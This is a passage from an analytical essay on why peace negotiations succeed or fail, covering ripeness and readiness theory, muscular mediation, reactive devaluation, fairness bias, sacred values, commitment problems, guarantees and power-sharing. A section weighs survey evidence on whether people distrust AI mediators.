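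The count depends on averages. King's College London's *Survey work identifies set of possible peace agreements* (2025) describes the agreements as preferable for "majorities on both sides", but an agreement can have a positive average value if a minority likes it very much and most people mildly dislike it. Like Adjusted Winner, the method also assumes that the value of one change does not depend on the others. Free movement might well be worth less to Israelis, or more to Palestinians, if there were a Palestinian state. *Revealing the space for agreement among groups in conflict* (Cavatorta and Groom, 2022) registered a design with 1,000 people on each side, but the Israeli sample was smaller.

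### Why the range produced no agreement

Even if both publics would have accepted 55 agreements, their leaders signed none of them. This is partly because it is leaders who negotiate. Cavatorta and colleagues recall that Ehud Barak, as Israel's prime minister, reportedly backed away from a deal with Syria that he had been willing to make, saying he needed time to prepare his public. Yasser Arafat reportedly said at Camp David in 2000 that he had no mandate to compromise on East Jerusalem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists unprepared populations among the reasons the Oslo process of the 1990s fell short of the hopes it had raised, along with a lack of political will and the United States' failure to offer meaningful incentives.

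Israelis also found the status quo much more tolerable than Palestinians did. In the 2022 survey, 41 percent of Palestinians ranked it last, below all eight agreements they saw. Only 17 percent of Israelis ranked it last, and 25 percent ranked it first. A government whose voters can tolerate the status quo has little reason to take risks to change it, even when a better arrangement is available.

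Many people on both sides doubted that any agreement was possible. *The Informative Process Model as a New Intervention for Attitude Change* reports surveys in which Israelis and Palestinians were more aware of the conflict's costs than confident that it could end peacefully. Only 41 percent of Israeli Jews and 37 percent of Palestinians preferred reaching a peace agreement to other options. These figures are compatible with the 55 agreements, because people ranking cards can assume that both sides will do what the card describes, while people asked about real peace talks have to consider whether the other side would keep its word.

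Among Israelis who had experienced the conflict's violence, directly or through someone they knew, only 23 agreements were acceptable to both sides, compared with 99 among other Israelis. (The paper's conclusion gives 29 instead of 23.) The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender and place of residence, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The data predate Hamas's attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and the researchers do not claim to know which of the 55 agreements both sides would still accept today.

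### Ripeness

The political scientist William Zartman argues that negotiators pay too much attention to terms and too little to timing. In his account, parties often settle on proposals that have been around for years, once their situation makes them reconsider. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) calls a conflict ripe when the parties perceive both a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. A mutually hurting stalemate is a deadlock that is painful to both sides and that neither can escape by escalating. Parties sense a way out when a negotiated solution seems possible and the other side seems willing to look for one.

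Acceptability describes a particular set of terms, while ripeness describes the parties' state of mind at a particular time. A conflict can be ripe even if the current proposal is bad. Acceptable terms may exist when neither government is looking for them, which may have been the case for the 55 agreements. The two are connected because both depend on what the parties expect from continuing to fight. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.9, it will refuse a proposal that gives it 0.7. If two failed offensives lower its estimate to 0.7, it will prefer the same proposal to war.

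Zartman's evidence comes largely from mediators. In El Salvador, FMLN guerrillas launched their largest offensive in November 1989 and fought their way into the capital. They failed to set off an uprising, and the government's supporters learned that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later wrote that the offensive made negotiation a serious possibility for the first time. Chester Crocker, an American diplomat, tried for years to arrange the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. He dated the turning point to late 1987, when the fighting in southern Angola was becoming a damaging stalemate. South Africa's own transition shows that expected pain can also lead to talks. The parties there began negotiating in 1990, when casualties were still fairly low, because they foresaw a catastrophe.

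These are accounts of successes, written by the people who brought them about. They fit the theory, but a proper test would also need to include painful deadlocks that did not end in success. Zartman himself discusses cases that fit less well. Pain can harden a party's resistance, as outside pressure did in Iran during the American hostage crisis. A few negotiations, including the Madrid talks on the Middle East, seem to have begun because an attractive opportunity came up. A side that is losing badly may also offer concessions to stop its losses, and the winner may accept them without being in any pain.

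Ripeness explains only why talks begin. Zartman argues that to finish them, negotiators have to develop an outcome that both sides find attractive, and that an agreement driven by pain alone tends to remain incomplete. One of his examples was the 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh, the enclave that Azerbaijan took by force in 2023.

### Recognising a ripe moment

Critics object that ripeness can be identified only in hindsight, by whether talks succeeded. Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, questioned whether the notion was useful for deciding when outsiders should intervene, and several other scholars called it a tautology.

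Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness before anyone knows how the talks will end. Leaders may say that the war cannot go on or that they could reach a deal with the other side, and researchers can check these statements against casualty figures. He holds that serious negotiation requires ripeness, but that a ripe moment may pass without talks. He concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come.

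The reply answers the charge of tautology, but two difficulties remain. First, Zartman accepts that some negotiations begin without ripeness but says these are not sincere, and he admits that sincerity is hard to judge at the outset. Any talks that a critic cites as having begun without a hurting stalemate can therefore be dismissed as insincere. Second, ripeness is hard to recognize in practice. In June 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and concluded that the Yugoslav parties did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, considered that a crucial misreading. If two experienced diplomats disagreed about the same moment, a mediator cannot expect to read the signs reliably, and "the time is not ripe" can become an excuse for doing nothing. Crocker instead concluded from his years of waiting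 that a mediator should use an unripe period to stay in contact with the parties, float ideas and work on the obstacles.

### Pruitt's readiness theory

The psychologist Dean Pruitt tried to make ripeness easier to work with by considering each party's readiness separately, since one side may be readier than the other. In his readiness theory, set out in *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (Pruitt 2005), readiness increases with a party's motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will succeed. Motivation grows as the party sees that it is not winning and that the costs or risks are intolerable. Strong pressure from powerful outsiders can also bring a party to the table. Because readiness is a matter of degree, a party may be ready for secret exploratory contacts well before it is ready for formal talks.

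Optimism matters because two exhausted enemies may each believe the other will never compromise. *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (Pruitt, 2015) traces how that belief changed in three conflicts. Near Oslo, Israeli academics with links to their government met officers of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) five times over about four months before Israel sent diplomats. In England, a mining executive hosted three years of secret meetings between white South African academics and the African National Congress. In Northern Ireland, Sinn Féin and the British government communicated for about nine years through a chain of two intermediaries, a moderate nationalist party and the Irish government.

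Each conflict also had a second secret channel. A conciliatory message was easier to believe when it arrived by both routes, and if one route failed, the other could continue. After a reporter exposed a link between British intelligence and Sinn Féin, embarrassed leaders on both sides shut it down, but the longer chain kept working.

Pruitt suggests that the first two conflicts moved faster because each side needed something from the other besides an end to attacks. White leaders in South Africa needed the ANC to calm the townships and get foreign sanctions lifted, and the ANC needed white cooperation to reach a new political order. Israel hoped the PLO would hold back Hamas and prevent a new uprising. That hope proved mistaken, perhaps because the PLO no longer needed Israel's help once they had an agreement.

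Readiness theory is a better guide than ripeness theory to what a mediator might do. *Resolving the Bougainville conflict* (Rosanowski, 2001) used it to study two New Zealand mediations in Papua New Guinea's civil war, drawing on its claim that light forms of mediation work better when the parties are strongly motivated to end the fighting. As an explanation, however, readiness theory has been tested no more severely than Zartman's ripeness theory. Pruitt developed it while studying Oslo, and all three conflicts he studied reached a negotiated agreement. The theory also has several variables and no fixed thresholds, so it can fit almost any history.

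### Creating ripeness by force

If pain brings parties to the table, a powerful outsider could supply the pain. Zartman accepts that mediators sometimes do this, and cites NATO's bombing of Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995. The strategy is known as muscular mediation. A powerful mediator drafts a compromise, weakens the stronger side until it accepts, and then threatens to abandon the weaker side unless it accepts too. Fearon's model shows why the last step is needed:

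| Situation | A's chance of winning | Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before outside pressure | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Outsiders arm B and bomb A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Outside help continues until B is winning | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

An equal split is acceptable only in the middle row. With too little pressure A refuses it, and with too much B does.

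Bosnia went through all three stages. By 1993 the Bosnian Serbs held about 70 percent of the country and were rejecting every peace plan. From 1994 the United States helped Croatia and Bosnia's Muslim-led government obtain arms and training, and NATO stepped up its air strikes. By September 1995 the Serbs had lost so much territory that they agreed to negotiate. The Muslim leader, Alija Izetbegović, was reluctant to settle because his side was winning. American officials warned him that they would not support him if he blocked a reasonable settlement. In November he accepted the Dayton agreement, which gave the Serbs autonomy in 49 percent of Bosnia.

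Whether this created ripeness is debatable. Zartman sees a hurting stalemate, in which the Serbs had suffered a temporary setback and the other side could not sustain its advance. But Izetbegović's forces were neither deadlocked nor in much pain when he signed. The pressure may simply have changed what each side could expect from fighting on, and therefore which terms it would accept.

It also led to terrible harm along the way. In July 1995, as the military balance turned against them, Serb forces seized the enclave of Srebrenica and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men. Until then, fear of foreign intervention had probably helped restrain them. Once intervention was under way, they had less to lose by attacking and less and less time to do it.

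Pressure can backfire in this way when the proposed deal threatens something that one side considers vital, that side can attack the other's civilians, and the mediator has not sent enough troops to protect them. All three conditions were present in Rwanda. In 1993 foreign donors pressed the Hutu government into an accord that gave Tutsi-led rebels half of the officers' posts and 40 percent of the other ranks in a merged army. The government had offered 10 percent. The mediators obtained a signature, but armed and powerful hardliners considered the terms intolerable. An American at the talks warned that they would never accept them. In 1994 Hutu extremists killed at least half a million Tutsi, and some 2,500 UN peacekeepers could not stop them. The guilt belongs to those who organised the killing, and historians disagree about how much the accord contributed.

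In Kosovo in 1999, NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia unless it accepted a plan that included a vote on the province's independence. Yugoslavia refused. After the bombing began, Yugoslav forces killed about 10,000 ethnic Albanians and drove some 850,000 out of Kosovo. Yugoslavia gave in after eleven weeks and accepted a version of the deal without the vote.

Three wars are too few to establish a rule, especially when the conditions were drawn from those same wars. Nobody knows what would have happened without the pressure, either. The wars do show that outsiders can sometimes force parties to sign, at a risk borne mostly by civilians. Whether agreements reached under pressure last is a separate question.

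### Power and the bargaining range

One moral objection to judging settlements by the bargaining range is that the range is centred on military strength. In the original example, A gets at least 0.6 of the territory because it would probably win a war, whatever its claim to the land. If A bought enough weapons to raise its chance of winning to 0.9, the range would move to between 0.8 and 1. A side also gets less if it would suffer more from war. If B's costs rise from 0.1 to 0.2, the division with equal gains gives A 0.75 instead of 0.7. A mediator who considers only what the parties will accept will therefore recommend larger concessions from the weaker and more vulnerable side, and governments may learn that they can get better settlements by building up their armies. The survey of Israelis and Palestinians raises the same worry, since the agreement with the largest joint gains would allow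 settlement building to continue.

The usual answer is that war would be worse for the weaker side too. B can expect only 0.2 from a war, and every division inside the range gives it at least that much. If a mediator proposes an equal split on principle and A refuses, B may end up in a war it will probably lose. This answer is strong when the balance of power is fixed, but weaker when outsiders could change it, as they did in Bosnia, because they are then partly responsible for where the range lies.

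A mediator can also choose among the divisions within the range. One who believes that A and B have equal claims can propose a division close to 0.6, the acceptable outcome nearest to an equal split. But A would then gain almost nothing from peace, and even a small increase in its strength after signing could make war attractive again.

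## How parties judge an offer: its source, their own sense of fairness, and values they will not trade

In Fearon's model, A accepts any division that gives it more than it could expect from war, regardless of who proposed the division or whether A thinks it is fair. Experiments, some with people living through a violent conflict, suggest that both matter.

Ruth and Daniel are partners closing their business, and Ruth might reject an offer from Daniel even if it gives her more than she could get in court. She may distrust the offer and value it less because it came from an adversary, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Or she may sincerely believe that whoever put in more capital should get more, while Daniel just as sincerely believes in an equal split. Each has then made a self-serving judgement of fairness by preferring the principle that happens to favour them. Or the firm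 may bear the name of Ruth's late father, and she may think it shameful to sell the name at any price. The name is then a sacred value, one that a person refuses to trade for any material benefit.

A mediator could deal with Ruth's distrust by presenting Daniel's offer as the mediator's own. That would not change her view of what is fair, and if the name is what she cares about, a higher bid for it might make her angrier.

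### Who made the offer

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested reactive devaluation with real peace plans. In the first study, Israeli Jews who thought an Israeli-written plan came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who thought it came from their own government. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

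The second study also showed that people can discount an offer from their own government. When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish hawks, like Arabs, thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary, but Jewish doves did not. A third study explored whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposes them. "Security cooperation", for example, might suggest joint patrols when a friendly government proposes it and a loophole when an enemy does.

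Discounting an adversary's offer can be reasonable, although the same suspicion also applies to good offers. If Daniel seems keen for Ruth to have the company van, she may well wonder what is wrong with it. The Israelis in the first study could not be sure how the plan would work in practice, and they believed the other side wanted it.

Fearon's example shows how this can prevent a settlement. A expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.2, so a division that gives A 0.7 leaves each side 0.1 better off. Suppose each side values anything the other proposes at 0.15 less. A then values its share at only 0.55 if B proposes the division, and B values its share at only 0.15 if A proposes it, so each refuses the other's offer. Both would accept the same division from a mediator whom neither distrusted.

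Even a speaker's accent can affect how people judge a proposal. Grant, Shahwan and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, played 449 Jewish Israelis the same proposal, in Hebrew, from a Palestinian delegate. Listeners rated how good it was for Israel on a seven-point index, and the average was 3.52 when the speaker had no detectable Arabic accent and 3.12 when his accent was heavy. They also judged the heavily accented speaker himself more harshly, which explained the difference in ratings of the proposal. The effect is small, and the proposal scored below the midpoint in both cases. The researchers collected the data a few months before Hamas's attack of October 2023.

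### Each side's idea of a fair result

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) argue in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that self-serving judgements of fairness are an important cause of impasse, meaning talks that end without agreement. Much of the evidence comes from a simulated lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of case material, predict what a judge awarded, and say what settlement they consider fair. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and each side pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

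*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) summarises a 1993 version with 160 students. Plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. Both differences are large relative to the judge's award of $30,560. Pairs with wider gaps took longer to settle and were more likely to fail to reach a settlement.

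Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found a similar pattern in a simulated labour dispute. The size of negotiators' biases strongly predicted how long their strikes lasted. Giving negotiators background information about the dispute made the bias worse, perhaps because each side had more facts to choose from.

Fearon attributed such disagreements to private information, such as what Japan knew about its army and Russia did not. In the lawsuit, however, both sides had the same case file and knew that they did. They also had a reason to predict the award honestly, because the researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

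A wide gap might still only reflect stubbornness, so an experiment published in 1995 varied when people learned their roles (described in Autor's 2006 lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Some participants knew which side they were on before they read the file, while others found out only after they had read it and made their estimates. The idea was that people can more easily read evidence in a biased way than revise an unbiased estimate afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached impasse more often.

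Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. The effect went in the same direction but was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that there was no effect. They call the replication a success, partly because self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the difference they found, but that verdict is generous. The bias appears in several experiments, but it is much less certain how many failed negotiations it causes.

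In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias by having both sides list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Of the 49 pairs of business students who negotiated the lawsuit, 23 made these lists. One of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 with the lists and $21,783 without them. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected their opponent to have it and thought themselves immune.

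Across both groups, predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. Even a $41,800 gap leaves room for a deal at the start. Under the rules Autor sets out, a pair that never settles pays $50,000 in combined fees, so by their own predictions both sides would gain from settling immediately if those predictions are less than $50,000 apart. After one failed round, settling can save them only $40,000, and a pair with a $41,800 gap no longer has a bargaining range. Some pairs may have lost their bargaining range while holding out for what they considered fair.

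Listing the weaknesses of one's own case may reduce bias in predictions more than bias in judgments of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky gave a revised version of the case to 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side. The exercise reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but the bias in what they considered fair persisted. They also cite a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which a similar exercise did not even improve predictions.

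There is less evidence from real negotiations. Babcock and Loewenstein review a field study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable to their own. The two sides' choices reflected a self-serving bias, which was related to impasse. Autor points out, though, that the answers may have been strategic and that the negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides.

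A technically fair proposal is as subject to this bias as any other. If a mediator proposes an equal split because a formula requires it, Daniel will probably think the formula is fair, and Ruth will probably find a reason it does not apply.

### Values that parties will not trade

Fearon argued that governments can usually settle a dispute over an indivisible issue through compensation. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond to compensation when they regard the issue as sacred. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

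All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, and some ruled out any trade, however great the benefit to their people. Forty-six percent of the settlers would never give up land, and more than 80 percent of the refugees would never give up the right of return to their former homes in Israel. Among the students, 54 percent held both the right of return and Jerusalem sacred.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one of the settlers' surveys, the versions were:

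| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees; there are two states |
| With a material incentive | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |

The incentive reduced opposition among settlers and students who did not regard the issue as sacred, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition to the deal among those who did. Refugees with sacred values reacted in the same way. In another survey, settlers with sacred values reacted just as badly to a non-monetary incentive, a promise that Israelis would live in peace and prosperity.

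Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. When Israel conceded something it held sacred, the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. The odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack also fell by about half.

Some of these concessions may have had practical value. A formal renunciation of the right of return could protect Israel from future claims, even if the deal already excluded refugees. A material benefit is harder to find in the version for students in which Israel apologised for the wrongs done to the Palestinian people and recognised their right to a state. The concessions also did not make participants more confident that the deal would work, so greater optimism does not explain the change.

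The participants were judging hypothetical deals, and they might have found a real billion dollars more tempting. Negotiators also have a reason to claim that something is beyond price, since this may win them better terms. Two leaders whom Ginges and colleagues quote from interviews in 2006 could have had this motive. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas wanted Israel to apologize for 1948 before any talks about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognize Israel as a Jewish state before Israel dealt with it. Anonymous survey respondents have much less to gain from bluffing.

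In the 2022 survey by Cavatorta and colleagues, Israelis most valued recognition, which is consistent with this because it transfers no land or money. But adding up the values of separate changes, as the survey did, assumes that enough of one can make up for the loss of another, which is not true for someone with a sacred value.

### Whether peace seems possible

People may also oppose compromise because they think it would be pointless. In Pruitt's readiness theory, optimism makes people more willing to negotiate. But willingness could also cause optimism, if people who already favour talks persuade themselves that talks will succeed.

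Monthly polls of Jewish Israelis by the Peace Index project help separate the two. From July 2001 to March 2020, the pollsters asked whether respondents expected negotiations with the Palestinian Authority to lead to peace in the coming years, and whether they supported holding them. Changes in expectations predicted later changes in support, even after allowing for earlier support, violence and diplomatic events. Changes in support did not predict later expectations. A one-standard-deviation rise in expectations raised net support (the share in favour minus the share against) by an estimated 4.4 points immediately, with smaller effects over the following 16 months.

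When Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, unexpectedly visited Israel in November 1977, Israelis became willing to give up more territory for peace. When Hamas unexpectedly won the Palestinian elections of January 2006, support for negotiations fell. The views of left-wing and right-wing voters shifted in the same direction each time.

Both events changed more than expectations. Hamas's victory also changed whom Israel would be negotiating with, so a voter could turn against talks without becoming more pessimistic about peace in general. The polls also left out Palestinians. Even so, they suggest that some opposition that looks ideological is partly pessimism, and that people may accept terms they once rejected if they start to believe those terms could lead to peace.

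### Offers from a machine

An AI mediator might avoid reactive devaluation because it belongs to neither side. An AI that advises one side doesn't have this advantage. If Dmitriev's software helps draft Russia's terms, Kyiv still receives them from Moscow and may discount them for that reason.

People may discount a machine's proposals too. Each side gains 0.1 from the division that gives A 0.7, so both will accept it only if they discount it by less than that. If both sides count a machine's proposals as worth 0.05 less, an AI mediator can get them to accept a division that they would refuse from each other, but if the discount is 0.12, they will refuse it from the mediator too.

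The best evidence of such distrust comes from public deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in running a citizens' discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to people.

Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. They also rated the quality of the deliberation 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It is modest, at about 0.15 of a standard deviation for interest and 0.22 for quality. The penalty was larger among people who saw great risks in AI, while those who saw large benefits showed little or none.

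Respondents particularly disliked having AI summarise content, structure arguments and aggregate opinions, all of which an AI mediator would have to do. They were about as happy for AI to check facts as for people to do it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People see machines as impersonal and cold. They accept this in technical work that calls for objectivity, but not in political communication, where they expect authenticity and accountability.

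People who have used AI facilitation seem more positive. Tessler and colleagues cite deliberations on a Stanford platform that participants rated as highly, on several measures, with an automated facilitator as with a human one. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) notes that the German respondents did not see anything an AI had produced. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience may reduce the penalty, but reply that most people must decide whether to take part before they have any. Similarly, a government considering an AI mediator can refuse at the outset and never find out how well the system works.

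Experiments with simulated disputes have not isolated the effect of labelling a mediator as AI or human. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, found that an AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did, but participants learned only afterwards which of the others were AI. Before the dispute, the researchers kept people assigned to an AI mediator waiting for about five minutes, presumably so that an instant match would not reveal that the mediator was AI. Bergen and Kraus measured students' trust after a preparatory conversation with either an AI or a human mediator, but the conversations also differed, so a difference in trust could come from what the mediator said.

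None of these experiments attributed an adversary's offer to AI, and none involved the parties to a violent conflict. The German survey cannot show how people would judge an AI's offer against an enemy's, because its respondents had no enemy. A direct test would repeat the first study by Maoz and colleagues but also tell some people that a human mediator had written the plan and others that an AI had.

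Even then, people at war may ask whose AI it is. If a company in a country that arms their enemy built it, they might see it as representing the enemy.

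## Commitment and sequencing: whether promises can be kept

Two enemies may be unable to settle even if they trust the mediator, agree on what is fair and want the war to end. This can happen when carrying out the deal would weaken one of them, because the other may then want better terms. Fearon listed this commitment problem among the reasons rational governments fight.

### A fair deal that B refuses

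Suppose A and B are equally strong, so each has a 0.5 chance of winning the whole territory, which is worth 1, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side's expected payoff from war is therefore 0.4. They agree to split the territory equally, which is proportional, envy-free and equitable, and leaves each side 0.1 better off than war would. But B must disarm first, and A would then win a new war with probability 0.8.

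| Situation | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for B that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides armed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| B has disarmed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| B has disarmed, and a guarantor would cost A 0.3 for attacking | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Once B has disarmed, A can threaten to attack unless B accepts new terms. B could then keep at most 0.3, because A would rather fight than accept less than 0.7. B can get 0.4 by fighting now, so it refuses to sign. A more generous offer would not help, since A could demand new terms as easily after promising B 0.6 as after promising 0.5. A may be sincere, but B has no way to check, and A's next leader may think differently.

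An outside power can save the deal by penalizing an attack. A further penalty of 0.3 would leave A expecting only 0.4 from attacking, less than the half it already has. A's threat would then not be credible, and B could safely refuse to renegotiate. If A were certain of the penalty, anything above 0.2 would be enough. If A thinks there is only an even chance that the outside power will act, the expected penalty is 0.15 and attacking is worth 0.55, which is more than A's half. For a penalty of 0.3 to work, A must think the chance is better than two in three.

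### Outside guarantees

Walter (1997) argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that this problem makes civil wars so hard to settle. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiators resolved 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. States keep their armies when they make peace, so a state whose enemy cheats may be no worse off than before. But the sides in a civil war have to merge their forces into one army while no neutral police or court can protect whoever disarms.

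Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended in those years, 17 of which included formal talks between the parties. Outsiders guaranteed the parties' security in six of the 17, and all six reached a settlement. Only two of the other eleven did, Colombia and Yemen, where the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband. The correlation between guarantees and settlement is 0.84 across all 41 wars and 0.78 among the 17.

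Outsiders may offer guarantees only when talks are already going well, which would produce the same correlation. Walter first looked separately at the 17 wars that had talks. Longer and deadlier wars were more likely to end in a settlement among all 41 wars, but not among these 17. This fits Zartman's view that pain explains why talks begin but not why they succeed. Second, she checked whether parties signed and carried out agreements as soon as they had resolved their political differences. In Uganda in 1985, the parties agreed to share power and create a joint army, but nobody carried out the terms after Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force.

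The checks do not rule out that guarantors picked the most promising of the 17 talks. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, points out that nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about. Walter's coding also favors her theory. She counted massive deployments as guarantees if they brought peace, which builds success into the definition. She counted the Ethiopian emperor's promise to protect Sudanese rebels in 1972, but not the African force promised to Chad in 1979, which failed to arrive on schedule. If Chad counted as guaranteed, guarantees would have worked in six of seven cases, still a much better record than the two settlements in the remaining ten wars.

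According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs a stake in the country, enough force to punish cheating, and some visible sign of resolve. Britain sent 1,200 Commonwealth troops to Zimbabwe for the transition agreed in 1979, and stationed soldiers where the guerrillas assembled to disarm. Robert Mugabe, who led the guerrillas, called this "the really vital element". Both sides also had escape routes, which do not punish cheating but make betrayal less disastrous for the victim. Many of the assembly points were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so the fighters could escape if the Rhodesian army attacked, and white settlers kept their right to British citizenship so they could leave too.

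Some successful guarantees involved little force. Nicaragua's 1989 settlement had 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, too few to defeat either side. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether forceful guarantees are necessary.

Walter found only a weak link between mediation and settlement, and half of the successful settlements had no mediator. She concludes that mediators are only as effective as the guarantees their governments will offer. If so, better drafting by a person or a machine cannot by itself save a deal like the one between A and B. A mediator without troops can still identify who would be exposed at each stage and who might protect them.

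### Peacekeepers

Governments and international organisations often provide guarantees by sending peacekeepers. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, studied 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars, 47 of which had ended in renewed war by the end of 1999. At first sight, peacekeepers made little difference, since war resumed in 39 percent of cases with them and 42 percent without.

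This comparison is misleading because peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. The UN rarely sends them after one side has won outright, and peace is usually more stable after a victory. Among wars since 1989 with no clear winner, peace failed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 with them. Fortna then used a statistical model that controlled for how the war ended, its length and death toll, the country's level of development and several other differences.

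After 1989, the estimated risk of renewed war was 68 percent lower while peacekeepers were present. The estimated reduction was 84 percent when peace that lasted after they left was also counted as part of their effect. For the whole period since the Second World War, the estimated reduction while peacekeepers were present was 32 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

The estimates for different types of mission are less certain, because the model for the years after 1989 included only 51 periods of peace. Unarmed observers reduced the risk by 81 percent and lightly armed traditional missions by 86 percent, while missions authorised to impose peace by force reduced it by only 43 percent. This is surprising, because observers can hardly penalise anyone. They may help by showing each side that the other is complying, or the parties that accept observers may be the ones that already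 intend to keep the peace. Fortna's model cannot rule out the second explanation, because it has no direct measure of intentions. It does include whether the parties had signed a treaty, but signing one had no statistically significant effect on how long peace lasted.

### Power-sharing and implementation

Power-sharing addresses the commitment problem by leaving the weaker side some means of protecting itself. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie distinguish four kinds: political (such as cabinet posts), territorial (such as regional autonomy), military (such as places in a joint army), and economic. In a 2003 study of 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, they found that peace was more likely to last when the agreement included more of these kinds.

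It matters whether researchers measure promises or their fulfilment. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, describes Hartzell and Hoddie's finding as being about settlements that *promise* power-sharing. *Mediated War and Civil War* attributes the benefit to arrangements the parties *implemented*, and parties can hardly implement them if war resumes first. Hartzell and Hoddie avoid one source of bias by comparing negotiated settlements only with each other. But parties that already trust each other may also find it easier to share power, and controlling for a war's length or death toll does not measure that trust. Caplan also cites Martin, who doubts that bargains between elites are critical and gives more weight to territorial power-sharing and proportionality in the armed forces.

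Power-sharing can partly substitute for outside protection. Walter found that Sudan's 1972 agreement had the weakest guarantee among her cases but detailed provisions for southern self-government and a mixed army in the south. Lebanon's vague agreements of 1958 and 1976 needed many thousands of foreign troops. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, she argues that groups will carry out a settlement if they get both security guarantees and a share of power. Rwanda's 1993 accord provided for peacekeepers and specified in detail how the army would be divided, yet it ended in genocide. Walter could reply that 2,500 peacekeepers were not a credible guarantee, but that is easier to judge now that the outcome is known.

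The University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix scores how fully parties have carried out 34 comprehensive agreements, rating each of 51 types of provision every year for up to a decade after signing. Madhav Joshi and Jason Quinn have used it to link fuller implementation to longer peace. Conciliation Resources' *Eyes on the long term* also cites their finding that detailed agreements correlate with long-term reductions in violence.

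Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, since renewed fighting stops implementation. Annual scores help, because researchers can check whether implementation in one year predicts peace in the next. But a government that is planning to fight may stop keeping its promises well before fighting resumes.

### The order of issues

Sequencing covers both the order in which negotiators take up issues and the order in which the parties carry out the agreement. Negotiators can, for example, settle every issue in one night and give the parties ten years to implement the terms.

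Negotiators can start with the easy issues. Early agreements can show that progress is possible and let each side see whether the other keeps its word. But they can also use up concessions that negotiators might have traded for concessions on harder issues. Suppose A could make a concession on water that costs it 2 points and is worth 5 to B, while B could make one on trade that costs it 2 and is worth 5 to A. Each side would refuse to make its concession alone because it would lose 2 points, but exchanging the two would leave each side 3 points better off.

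In a package, one intractable issue can hold up all the others while people continue to die. A package also does not solve the commitment problem. If B opens its markets in January and A is supposed to release the water in June, A may decide in May that it no longer needs to.

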